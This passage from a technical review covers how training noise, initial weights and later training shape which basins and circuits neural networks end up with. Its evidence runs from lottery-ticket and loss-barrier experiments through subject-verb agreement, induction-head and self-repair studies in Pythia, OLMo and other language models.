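Width has less effect when data is unlimited. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on sparse parity with new examples at every step. The error stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly, as if training had found the right inputs by chance.

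None of a million runs finished far ahead of the rest, whereas a random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, since its first guess is as likely to be right as any later one. Wider networks learned faster up to a point, but then the benefit levelled off. With a random search, it would have kept growing.

Barak and colleagues attribute this to a weak signal in the gradient. Their formula can be applied to a single ReLU neuron with 51 inputs, four of them relevant, whose incoming weights all start at 1. The average gradient has a magnitude of about 0.0011 for each relevant input and 0.00007 for each of the others. This is a difference of about 16 times, even though the neuron can't yet solve the task.

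That signal is tiny compared with the noise. Each example contributes −1, 0 or 1 to the gradient, so it takes about 380,000 examples for the random error in the average to shrink to 0.0011. SGD accumulates the signal over many steps, and the network's error begins to fall only when the relevant weights have grown enough.

The two groups probably found different benefits from width because their training data differed. With endless new examples, many neurons can eventually pick up the signal, so adding more neurons saves little time. If the dataset is small and fixed, only neurons with lucky initial weights may be able to detect the signal.

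Barak and colleagues also trained networks several times from the same starting weights, using different examples each time. Networks that shared starting weights took similar times to learn, but the time differed from one set of starting weights to another. For this task, the starting weights largely determined how long learning took, and gradient noise made little difference.

### Loss barriers

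In larger networks, different batch orders can lead to different solutions even from the same starting weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured when this stops. They trained an image classifier for $k$ steps, made two copies, and trained each to the end with a different batch order and different random changes to the images. Then they mixed the final weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, in varying proportions and measured the error of each mixture:

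$$\text{barrier}=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}E\big(\alpha W_1+(1-\alpha)W_2\big)-\tfrac12\big(E(W_1)+E(W_2)\big)$$

Here $E$ is the share of images that the network classifies incorrectly. Using the loss in place of $E$ gives a loss barrier.

For example, a single linear neuron that computes $awx$ can learn to output $x$ with $w=1$ and $a=1$, or with $w=2$ and $a=0.5$. Averaging these two sets of weights gives a neuron that computes $1.125x$, which is close to correct, so the barrier is low. The weights $w=-1$ and $a=-1$ also give exactly $x$, but averaging them with the first set makes both weights zero. The resulting neuron always outputs 0, so the barrier is high.

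If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected, and researchers usually place them in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. Frankle and colleagues called a network stable if its barrier was below 2 percentage points. They repeated each test with three sets of starting weights and three training runs from each.

Only LeNet was stable from the start. For the other networks, mixtures of two copies trained from the same starting weights could do no better than random guessing. Yet all of them became stable on test images well before the end of training:

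| Network | Dataset | When it became stable |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | From the start |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | After about 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | After 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | After 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | After 20% |

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could have created this pattern. To check, the researchers trained each copy of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run, no matter when they made it. The barriers were almost the same as with the shorter runs.

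The result depends partly on whether stability is measured on training or test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later than on test images, and Inception-v3 didn't become stable at any point tested. "Stable" means only that the network's final basin is fixed. Most of the training remains, and the weights continue to change.

### Why some tickets need later weights

The original ticket experiment works on only some networks. When Frankle and colleagues heavily pruned standard versions of ResNet-20, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and retrained them, accuracy fell by 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points. The pruned networks did about as well as ones with randomly chosen connections or new random weights.

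They therefore rewound the surviving weights to their values at step $k$, early in training, instead of returning them to their starting values. The subnetworks then matched the full networks' accuracy once $k$ was late enough, after 0.8% of training for ResNet-20 and 5.5% for ResNet-50. This was close to the point where the subnetworks became stable, which came earlier than it did for the full networks.

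A likely explanation is that a mask suits the solution it came from. Pruning keeps the weights that were large at the end of one training run. Before the network is stable, another run with different batches may end in a different basin, where other weights matter. Once the network is stable, runs tend to reach the same basin, so a mask from one run also suits another.

Experiments with learning rates provide some support for this. Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets in deeper networks by lowering the learning rate or using warm-up, which raises it gradually at the start of training. Later experiments showed that these changes also made the subnetworks stable from the start. But the changes could improve stability and the mask's performance separately, so the results don't prove that stability makes the mask work.

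The link between stability and full accuracy also depends on the amount of pruning. In ResNet-20, the two appeared at about the same time when between 51.2% and 13.4% of the weights remained. With more than 80% left, the network has so many weights to spare that even random pruning works. When less than 13.4% remained, no rewinding point that the researchers tried gave full accuracy.

Frankle's thesis, also titled *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, reflects this change. It claims that computer vision networks typically contain such subnetworks "from an early point in training", not necessarily from the start. Training has already shaped the weights by then, so finding a good subnetwork at that point doesn't show that the starting weights contained one.

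### One changed weight

Frankle and colleagues' copies ended in different basins after training with different noise, but other small differences might have the same effect. To test this, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the differences in noise by training two copies of a network on the same batches, in the same order, with the same changes to the images. They also controlled for small random differences in hardware calculations. The only difference was a small change to one copy's weights.

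At the start of training, altering a single weight of ResNet-20 was enough to create a loss barrier between the two final networks. The direction of the change hardly mattered this early. Only 0.5% of the way through training, the same small changes had much less effect. Halfway through training, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the starting weights, created a barrier.

These barriers could have appeared even if the two networks differed only in the order of their neurons. Kwok and colleagues tried to undo any reordering by matching similar neurons in the two networks, but the barriers didn't fall. A better matching method might still lower them. The networks' internal activity also differed, which suggests that many of the differences went beyond neuron order.

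In ResNet-20, neither the distance between the two networks' weights nor the barrier grew exponentially. These results therefore don't seem to have the same explanation as Saad and Solla's plateau, where small early leads grow exponentially. Kwok and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

They also tested which settings make training less sensitive:

- A wider, shallower network, longer warm-up and larger batches made training more stable.
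- Adam and weight decay made it less stable.
- Combining the wider, shallower network with longer warm-up helped more than either alone, but didn't remove the barriers from changes made at the start.

The comparison doesn't isolate width, because the wider network also had fewer layers. Kwok and colleagues suggest the wider network was more stable because its training was closer to lazy training, in which the features barely change. If so, width can make the outcome more predictable without helping a few specialised neurons emerge.

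### More pre-training can make language models less stable

Starting from a trained network usually makes further training more stable. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, longer pre-training generally made fine-tuning on a new task less sensitive to small changes. This wasn't always true of language models.

The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of language models, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the five tasks, the final checkpoint produced the largest barriers. Longer pre-training also sometimes made OLMo, a larger language model, less stable when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. They speculate that the models had fitted their pre-training data too closely and become brittle, but they didn't test this.

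These results show that stability doesn't always increase with the amount of training. But they come from fine-tuning finished or partly trained models, so they don't establish when the outcome of pre-training itself becomes fixed.

The ticket results from image classifiers are also weak evidence about which circuits a language model will keep. Frankle and Carbin tested only small image tasks, and iterative pruning can require 15 or more complete training runs, which would take an enormous amount of compute for a large language model. Pruning in a single round takes less compute, and Frankle and colleagues used it for their ImageNet networks, but in LeNet it found larger tickets that learned more slowly than those found by iterative pruning.

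### What noise is needed for

The butterfly experiments show that a difference in one weight is enough to make two runs end in different basins, without any difference in gradient noise. Networks also become harder to divert as training continues, even when there is no difference in noise to average out.

In ordinary training, however, noise helps determine which basin the network ends in. Two copies of ResNet-20 with the same starting weights can end in different basins because they train on different batches early on. After the network becomes stable, this noise no longer changes the basin, but it may still merge or remove neurons.

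The starting weights alone therefore don't determine which basin most of these image classifiers reach. If the batches and everything else are also fixed, the result is fixed too. But when changing one weight can change the outcome, the final basin would be very hard to predict by inspecting the network at the start. Broader features may still be predictable, such as which frequencies are likely to survive in modular addition.

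### Tickets from grokked networks

Minegishi and colleagues used the ticket method to study grokking. They trained a network with 48 hidden neurons on addition modulo 67, using 40% of the pairs. They then pruned 60% of the weights, reset the rest to their starting values and retrained the network.

The result depended on when the researchers took the mask. Masks taken after about 25,000 epochs (passes through the training set), when the network had grokked, nearly removed the delay before generalisation, so training and test accuracy rose almost together. Networks with earlier masks never fully generalised, and their final accuracy matched the full network's accuracy when the researchers took the mask.

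The researchers had to train the full network until it grokked before they could get a mask that worked. Applying the mask to the starting weights brought in information from that run, so this doesn't mean that the network could have skipped the delay.

Minegishi and colleagues also tested whether the tickets learned faster only because they had a smaller weight norm. They scaled down the starting weights of full networks to match a ticket's norm, but these networks generalised more slowly than the ticket. They also used four other methods to prune networks equally heavily before training, and these networks did worse than the full network. The pattern of connections therefore matters as well as the number and size of the weights.

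The researchers conclude that weight norm can't explain grokking by itself. But their control matched only the norm of the initial weights, while Varma and colleagues' theory concerns how much output a trained circuit produces for a given norm. The results are compatible with that theory, because a good mask could help by leading to a more efficient circuit.

The mask changed fastest when test accuracy was rising most steeply, between 16,000 and 20,000 epochs. This can be consistent with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the generalising circuit forms gradually before accuracy jumps, because a mask has a sharp threshold. If many weights are close to the cut-off, a gradual change in their sizes can replace much of the mask quickly.

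In another experiment, the researchers started from a network that had memorised its training examples and used edge-popup to prune it without changing any weights:

| Method | Test accuracy after 600 epochs | After 2,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Training with weight decay | 53% | 100% |
| Pruning only | 68% | 92% |
| Both | 82% | 100% |

Minegishi and colleagues take this as evidence that finding a good subnetwork is enough to turn memorisation into generalisation. The memorising network may already have contained much of the generalising circuit. But edge-popup learned its scores from the training examples, and even a wide random network can contain good subnetworks, so the pruning itself could have created the circuit. Applying the same pruning to an untrained network would help distinguish these possibilities.

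### Same basin, different circuits

Two networks in the same basin can use different circuits when some of their neurons are redundant. Suppose two neurons have identical incoming weights, so either can do a certain job. In one network their outgoing weights are 1 and 0, and in another they are 0 and 1. Every weighted average of the two networks has outgoing weights that add up to 1, so it gives the same output and the loss barrier between them is exactly zero. But ablating the first neuron breaks the first network and has no effect on the second.

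In this example, the barrier is zero because the neurons can replace each other. Something similar may happen when several attention heads in a language model can do the same job. In that case, a low barrier would not be enough to tell which head does it.

Kwok and colleagues found that real networks in the same basin, with no barrier between them, still had different internal activity. They think this is probably because such networks can perform differently on individual examples, even when their average loss is the same.

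A high barrier also doesn't prove that two networks use different circuits. The linear neurons with weights of 1 and −1, for instance, compute exactly the same function. To tell whether two networks share a circuit, researchers have to compare what the components do, for example by ablating them in both networks.

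## What happens to circuits in language models after a behaviour is learned

Researchers can also compare circuits across checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training. In the language models studied so far, the components behind a behaviour often keep changing long after the model's performance has levelled off. Subject-verb agreement comes to depend on far fewer neurons, which is consistent with consolidation, but induction heads replace one another without becoming fewer. When researchers remove a component from a trained model, other parts often partly compensate.

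### Agreement in the first 2% of training

Yao and colleagues followed subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten training runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. Pythia is a family of open language models named by their number of parameters. Each training run lasted 143,000 steps and has 154 public checkpoints.

In the test sentences, a second noun separates the subject from the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors". Each sentence is paired with one that differs only in the subject's number, such as "The guards near the doctors". A pair counts as correct only if the model ranks the correct verb form above the incorrect one in both sentences, so a model that always chooses the singular scores zero.

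At step 512, every model scored below 2%. By step 2,000, the median accuracy of the ten Pythia-410M runs was 96.9%, and Pythia-1B reached 99.0%. By the end of training, the Pythia-410M median had fallen to 91.7% and Pythia-1B's accuracy to 94.8%.

To find the components responsible, Yao and colleagues measured the agreement gap, $G$. This is the average difference in log probability between the verb form that suits the original sentence and the one that suits its twin. In a model that has learned agreement, the gap is positive on the original sentence ($G^{b}$) and negative on the twin ($G^{s}$). They then calculated

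$$\text{necessity}=\frac{G^{b}-G_{\text{avg}}}{G^{b}},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{G^{b}-G_{\text{swap}}}{G^{b}-G^{s}}$$

For $G_{\text{avg}}$, they replace a component's activity with its average. For $G_{\text{swap}}$, they replace it with the component's activity on the twin sentence.

At the end of training, Pythia-1B had gaps of 3.48 and −3.48. Averaging out head 13.7 (layer 13, head 7, counting from 0) lowered the 3.48 gap to 1.15, so the head's necessity is 67%. Swapping in its activity from the twin lowered the gap to −1.25, a drop of 4.73 out of a possible 6.96, so its sufficiency is 68%. With the swap, the model preferred the wrong verb on average.

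### Fewer neurons at the subject

At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject's position by a gradient-based estimate of how much each supports agreement. They then looked for the smallest top-ranked group with at least 50% necessity and 50% sufficiency. They tested only group sizes that were powers of two and interpolated between them, so the neuron counts are estimates.

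| Model | Step 2,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Pythia-410M, median of eight seeds | 473 | 51 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 3 | 491 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 4 | 446 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

Most of the fall in group size came by step 18,000, well after the models had learned agreement. The smaller groups were mostly subsets of the earlier ones. All 21 of Pythia-1B's neurons at step 18,000 were among its 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final group. Across the Pythia-410M runs, the neurons present at every checkpoint after step 8,000 made up a median of 85% of the smallest group.

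The groups were less stable before that. In the eight ordinary seeds, between 43% and 73% of the neurons in the group at step 5,000 had belonged to the much larger group at step 2,000. After some early turnover, the circuit mainly shrank over a long period.

A measure that doesn't depend on the 50% cut-off shows the same trend. Yao and colleagues added the 1,024 highest-ranked neurons to Pythia-1B's main heads and recorded how much necessity rose. The top 16 neurons accounted for 12% of that rise at step 2,000 and 52% at the end of training.

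A group can shrink on these measures because a few neurons get stronger, the rest get weaker, or both. In Pythia-1B, the highest score of any subject neuron rose about eightfold between step 2,000 and the end of training, while the agreement gap grew by only 8%. The group therefore probably shrank at least partly because some neurons got stronger, and the others may still have contributed.

The trend is also less clear at a stricter threshold of 70%, where Pythia-1B's count rises again at the last checkpoint. Yao and colleagues suggest that the model had come to rely more on neurons just before the verb, which this count leaves out.

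### Runs in which the circuit grew again

In seeds 3 and 4, by contrast, the neuron groups grew again during loss spikes (sudden jumps in training loss), at about step 83,000 in seed 3 and step 123,000 in seed 4.

The new groups contained almost none of the old neurons. In seed 3, none of the 12 neurons from step 50,000 were in the final group of 30. In seed 4, only one of the 35 was in the final group of 255. Seed 3 kept its agreement ability throughout, and its group shrank again after the spike. Seed 4 lost much of its ability and relearned it, but training ended before its group could shrink.

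Yao and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a general pressure towards sparser circuits. This is only two runs, but the circuit in seed 3 became sparse twice, which makes it less likely that circuits shrink only because of something specific to an early stage of training.

Smaller increases happened without loss spikes. Seed 2's group grew from 23 neurons at step 50,000 to 48 at the end of training, and kept all of the original 23. Pythia-1B's group doubled between steps 18,000 and 50,000, and kept 20 of its original 21 neurons. A circuit can therefore grow by keeping its neurons and adding more, or by replacing nearly all of them with a larger group, and the number of neurons alone doesn't show which happened.

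### New heads carry the same signal

The attention heads that tell the verb whether the subject is singular or plural changed more than the neurons did. The table gives the lower of the necessity and sufficiency scores for each of the three main heads in Pythia-1B.

| Step | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | below 3.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
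| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Head 13.7 took over gradually, and the model used all three heads for thousands of steps. Their scores add up to roughly 80% at every checkpoint in the table, which is consistent with the same work shifting between them.

Many of the neurons stayed in use but changed which head they worked through. To show this, Yao and colleagues swapped a subject neuron's activity and measured the effect on the verb, then repeated the swap while blocking the neuron's influence on one head. Any effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the leading neurons worked mainly through head 15.7, then through both heads, and finally through head 13.7.

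The early heads read the subject's number almost entirely at the subject itself, but by the end of training, head 13.7 also read it at the preposition. This second path had barely existed at step 2,000 and was now about half as strong as the one from the subject.

None of the 11 models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. The leading head changed in six of the ten Pythia-410M runs. The new leading head was in an earlier layer in three of those runs, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one.

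The leading heads in the smaller models mostly became less dominant. The top score fell in eight of the ten Pythia-410M runs, in one case from 85% to 49%. So in these runs, consolidation describes the neurons at the subject better than it describes the attention heads.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues also built a small circuit for agreement in the final Pythia-1B model. They began with head 13.7 and 21 promising neurons, then removed three neurons that made almost no difference. The remaining 18 fall into two groups:

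- Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns. They stay nearly silent on singular nouns, and also on words that aren't nouns, so the circuit effectively treats the singular as the default.
- Eight neurons in the last two layers act on the verb prediction. Three support the correct form and five oppose it. Averaging out all five opposing neurons *increases* the agreement gap by about 25%.

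Head 13.7 connects the two groups. As in Gemma 2B, a single direction in the head's output carries almost all of the signal.

The circuit scored 78% on necessity and 83% on sufficiency, compared with 83% and 88% for the same head with all of the roughly 115,000 neurons in the relevant layers and positions. The small circuit also worked on sentences with relative clauses and on sentences from Wikipedia, but its sufficiency fell to 42% when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often".

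The count of 18 neurons isn't directly comparable with the counts in the first table, because Yao and colleagues selected these neurons partly by hand and the circuit covers two positions in the sentence instead of one. The circuit also isn't the model's complete mechanism for agreement, since head 15.2 still carries some of the signal.

### Induction heads that become attention sinks

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) found more turnover among induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. The paper is a single-author preprint covering one training run each of Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. The paper reports ten checkpoints per model, but its limitations section gives eight for OLMoE.

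Xu gave the models random tokens in which a pair AB appeared once and A appeared again later. A head passed the screen if, at the second A, its attention to B was at least 50 times a baseline for other positions. Xu then compared the heads that passed when the circuit first appeared with those that passed at the end, using

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{heads in both circuits}}{\text{heads in either circuit}}$$

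The overlap was 0.33 for Pythia-1B and OLMo, and 0.29 for OLMoE. Similar overlaps can result from different changes. If a circuit of four heads keeps two and replaces the other two, the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. If a circuit starts with one head and gains two, the overlap is 1/3, also 0.33, although the circuit hasn't lost any heads.

OLMo's circuit gained heads and lost none. Xu reports that two of its three final heads already passed the screen at 10 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training. If no other heads passed at that point, the overlap between that checkpoint and the final one would be 0.67, so OLMo's score depends heavily on which checkpoint counts as the start.

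Pythia-1B and OLMoE lost strong heads. OLMoE's two most selective early heads fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times, while one of the heads recruited later rose from 25 to 165 times.

Each circuit settled at between three and six heads early in training and then stayed about the same size or shrank slightly, although induction heads were replaced along the way. In Pythia-1B, the number of heads with any induction signal above the noise level rose from 20 at step 1,000 to 33 at the end of training. By contrast, Yao and colleagues found that agreement neurons mostly became fewer without being replaced.

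Some former induction heads became attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. A head always has to attend to something, and the first token may be a fairly harmless target when nothing else is relevant. By the end of training, 58% of heads in Pythia-1B, 81% in OLMo and 76% in OLMoE were sinks by Xu's measure. Once a head became a sink, it remained one at every later checkpoint.

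To see whether heads that failed the screen still mattered, Xu switched them off and measured the change in accuracy on the random sequences:

| Heads switched off | What they had become | Change early in training | Change at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three former induction heads in Pythia-1B | Sinks | −10.2 points | +0.3 points |
| Former induction head 10.2 in OLMoE | Sink | not reported | −0.3 points |
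| Former induction head 6.1 in OLMoE | Duplicate-token head | not reported | −3.1 points |
| Head 3.15 in OLMoE, never an induction head | Duplicate-token head throughout | not reported | −3.2 points |

A duplicate-token head attends from a token to an earlier copy of the same token. Xu argues that finding this copy is part of induction, so head 6.1 changed roles within the circuit rather than leaving it. The screen misses such heads because it checks only for attention to B. A low overlap is therefore partly due to the screen leaving out heads that are still necessary for induction.

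Only OLMoE showed this change of role, and at the final checkpoints the models got only about 4–5% of these predictions right. Removing Pythia-1B's early heads had lowered its accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, so its accuracy must have been at least 10.2% at that stage and later fallen by at least half. These experiments therefore don't show heads changing while the measured behaviour stays constant, although Xu describes the induction ability as stable. Tests on ordinary text might give a different result.

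### Stable algorithms, changing components

Replacing a component doesn't necessarily change how the model solves the task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits for four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

In Pythia-160M, a name mover head acquired its function after 4 billion training tokens, then suddenly lost it at 30 billion. Late in training, the model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a series such as "Thursday, Friday", also weakened. As it weakened, another head became better at the same thing, and the model's task performance didn't fall.

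Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm had changed, using sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". In the finished Pythia-160M, the circuit had three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer attention away from the repeated name.
3. Name mover heads copy the other name to the output, while copy suppression heads make the repeated one less likely.

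The researchers measured how much of the relevant effect at each step came from the expected types of head. The share stayed above 70% for the last step and generally above 50% for the others. They found no dramatic shifts in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, even when individual heads changed function.

This is good evidence that the main algorithm persisted on this task. A second mechanism could still have appeared or disappeared unnoticed, because the expected heads didn't explain the whole effect. The researchers didn't run this test on the agreement task, where head 13.7's new path from the preposition suggests that some details of the procedure changed.

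Stability can mean that the model's outputs stay the same, that the steps it computes stay the same, or that the same neurons and heads carry out those steps.

| Study | Behaviour | Algorithm | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, agreement | Mostly stable, with a small fall in accuracy | No direct test, but the route partly changed | Subject neurons mostly persisted and became fewer; leading heads often changed |
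| Xu, induction | Weaker on random sequences | No direct test | Heads joined, left or changed roles |
| Tigges and colleagues, names | Stable once learned in most models | Stable | Heads changed; circuit size varied |

Tigges and colleagues found no clear pattern in circuit size over time on any of the four tasks, one of which was subject-verb agreement. This seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' result in the same family of models, but the two groups measured circuit size differently. Tigges and colleagues counted attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so a circuit that shrank from 500 neurons to 30 across the same 12 blocks would still count as 12 blocks.

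Some of the variation could also come from the search method. Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that repeated searches on one finished model can return different circuits that work equally well. Without repeated searches at each checkpoint, it is hard to tell how much of the difference between two checkpoints' circuits comes from training.

### What remains after a component is removed

*The Hydra Effect* measured how much Chinchilla 7B compensates for a missing part, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. When the researchers removed one of the middle attention layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the score that the correct answer would otherwise have lost.

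This recovery had two sources. A later attention layer added more to the right answer's score, and MLP blocks that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. The MLP effect grew with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 it accounted for almost all of the recovery. Only the attention layer looks like a backup. The MLP blocks are counterweights to the leading answer, like those that Ahmad and colleagues later found in four language models.

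*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* extended the measurements to single attention heads and ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's score when a head is removed, minus the change expected from the head's direct contribution. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair too, even though no later heads or neurons could have compensated for them. The explanation is LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, $S$. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. Dividing by the smaller value, $S'$, then increases every remaining contribution:

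$$\Delta\text{score}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{score}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the right token has a score of 15 and the removed head contributed 0.5. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the score changes by $0.30-0.51=-0.21$. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the lost contribution, even though no other component has taken over the head's function. On average, LayerNorm made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. The researchers treat this figure as a rough guide because self-repair varied so much between tokens.

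Self-repair is therefore a poor measure of redundancy unless researchers separate true backups from counterweights and rescaling. *Explorations of Self-Repair* still gives evidence for true backups. It reports that GPT-2 small's backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text, with nothing removed from the model. They also copied names when researchers gave them the residual stream that the main name movers usually read. These heads can already copy names, but do so only in some contexts.

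The paper tentatively explains this with the iterative inference hypothesis. Several heads may respond to the same cue, and the first one to act may leave a signal that the later ones don't need to respond. Without the first head, the cue is still present but the signal is not, so a later head responds. This probably doesn't apply to every circuit, since the researchers' informal observations suggest that induction and previous-token heads are not repaired in this way.

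It is less clear why training would preserve backups. *The Hydra Effect* suggests that training may occasionally break a component, which would make redundancy useful, but doesn't test this. Tigges and colleagues similarly suggest that self-repair may keep behaviour steady while heads change function. One test would be to remove head 13.7 from the fully trained Pythia-1B and see whether its predecessor, head 15.7, becomes active again.

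### How self-repair can hide a circuit's size

Self-repair can make a circuit seem to shrink while its redundancy stays the same or grows. In an invented example, two heads, A and B, support the right answer. Early in training, each adds 1.5 to that answer's margin. Later, A adds 3 and B adds nothing, but if A is missing, B adds 2.1.

| Heads removed | Margin early in training | Margin later |
|---|---|---|
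| none | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| A | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| B | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Tigges and colleagues defined a circuit as the smallest set of connections that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance. Under a similar rule, the early circuit includes both heads and the later one includes only A. The circuit appears to have halved, but removing A harms the later model's performance less than the early model's.

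Removing heads one at a time could miss the later circuit altogether, since losing A costs only 0.9 and losing B costs nothing.

In practice, searches usually do better than this. *Explorations of Self-Repair* points out that compensation is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so the important ones still tend to stand out. Searches are most likely to misclassify components near the cut-off.

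Yao and colleagues tested necessity and sufficiency for whole groups of neurons, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They also found that changing the activity of neurons outside their final 18-neuron circuit had little effect on agreement. But they left the circuit intact, so this test couldn't have revealed a dormant backup. Gong and colleagues' method, which removes the known circuit first, could show whether redundancy also fell as the circuit became sparse.

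### Why checkpoints don't reveal the cause

Checkpoint studies show when a circuit changes, but not whether gradient noise, weight decay or competition caused the change. Comparing runs with different random seeds shows how much the outcome varies under the same training conditions. To find the effect of weight decay, for example, researchers would have to change it while keeping everything else fixed. They could start several runs from the same Pythia checkpoint at step 2,000, change weight decay in some and batch size in others, and compare the number of agreement neurons later.

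Yao and colleagues say they haven't explained the changes they found, and none of the simpler theories fits all of them. In the simplified model of circuit efficiency, weight decay in a deep network favours one strong copy over several weaker ones. That could explain why agreement came to depend on fewer neurons, but not why the leading head became less dominant in most of the Pythia-410M runs.

In the race between linear pathways, the leading pathway should keep its lead once the network has removed the error. But in Pythia-1B, head 13.7 overtook head 15.7 long after the model had learned agreement. A language model still makes errors on other text, so its weights keep changing even when its agreement accuracy doesn't. If a head also helps with other predictions, learning those could change its role in agreement. Studies of a single behaviour can't rule this out.

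## How well the surviving structures can be predicted

Researchers can currently forecast a model's behaviour better than the algorithm behind it, and the algorithm better than the components that will carry it out. An early checkpoint also contains heads, frequencies and strategies that will later disappear, and a researcher making a prediction has to tell them apart from the ones that will last. Tracing a finished circuit back through earlier checkpoints is easier, because the researcher already knows which components to look for.

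### What a fair test needs

Nobody can score a prediction about surviving structures without four things:

1. A named structure, such as a head, a frequency or an algorithm, and a rule for deciding whether it survived.
2. A moment of prediction, after which the forecaster may not look at the run.
3. A base rate, which is the score of a guess that ignores the state of the network.
4. Unseen runs, which played no part in building the predictor.

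The base rate matters for judging predictions when few structures survive, as with the frequencies that Ding and colleagues tried to classify. Pythia-1B has 128 attention heads, and Xu counts three of them in its final induction circuit, so predicting that no head will end up in the circuit is correct for 97.7% of heads.

It matters that a predictor is tested on training runs that weren't used to build it, because it can fit accidents of the runs that were. Testing on new runs also rules out forecasts based on a head's position in the network, because the same circuit can form in different heads when the starting weights differ. A forecast has to use measurements from the new run or facts about its data and architecture.

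### Finding the final heads is not enough

Xu's screen found two thirds of the final induction heads within the first 0.3–2% of training. This figure is the recall, the share of final heads that are present early. A forecaster also needs to know the persistence, the share of early heads that last to the end of training.

Two of Xu's models show how much these can differ. The counts below are for the checkpoint at which each circuit first appeared. They follow from Xu's figures if the recall and overlap scores refer to the same three final heads.

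| Model | Early heads | Final heads | In both | Recall | Persistence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 40% | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |

Two of the five early heads in Pythia-1B survived, so a prediction that all five would survive was right 40% of the time, compared with about 2% for heads chosen at random.

Xu also reports that a head's participation ratio can rise before the head does induction. This ratio measures how many independent directions the head's output uses across many inputs. It is 1 for a head that always writes along one direction and 10 for a head that uses ten directions equally. In Pythia-1B's strongest final induction head, the ratio jumped from 2.6 to 27 by 0.54 billion training tokens, but the head didn't pass the induction screen until 6.3 billion. In all ten final heads that Xu sampled from three models,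 the ratio was high at or before the checkpoint where the head passed.

This 2026 result comes close to forecasting a circuit before it forms, but Xu began with heads already known to have survived. The ratio also rose in heads that later stopped being induction heads, and it can be high in heads with other functions. To turn the ratio into a forecast, someone would have to flag every head where it rises early and count how many become and remain induction heads.

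### The trade-off between loss and complexity

Another approach compares whole solutions instead of heads. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, draw on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many settings of the weights can compute the same function. Bayesian inference gives every setting of the weights a probability and updates it as examples arrive. After $n$ examples, the region around a solution has a free energy of approximately

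$$nL+\lambda\ln n$$

where $L$ is the solution's average loss and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability.

The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures how precisely a solution's weights must be set. Near the solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^\lambda$. If the extra loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, these weights fill a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If it is only $w_1^2$, then $w_2$ can take any value and the weights fill a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=\frac12$. In simple cases like these, each weight that the data determine adds a half to $\lambda$, and directions in which the loss is flat add nothing. Duplicate neurons create flat directions, so a highly redundant network can still have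 a low $\lambda$.

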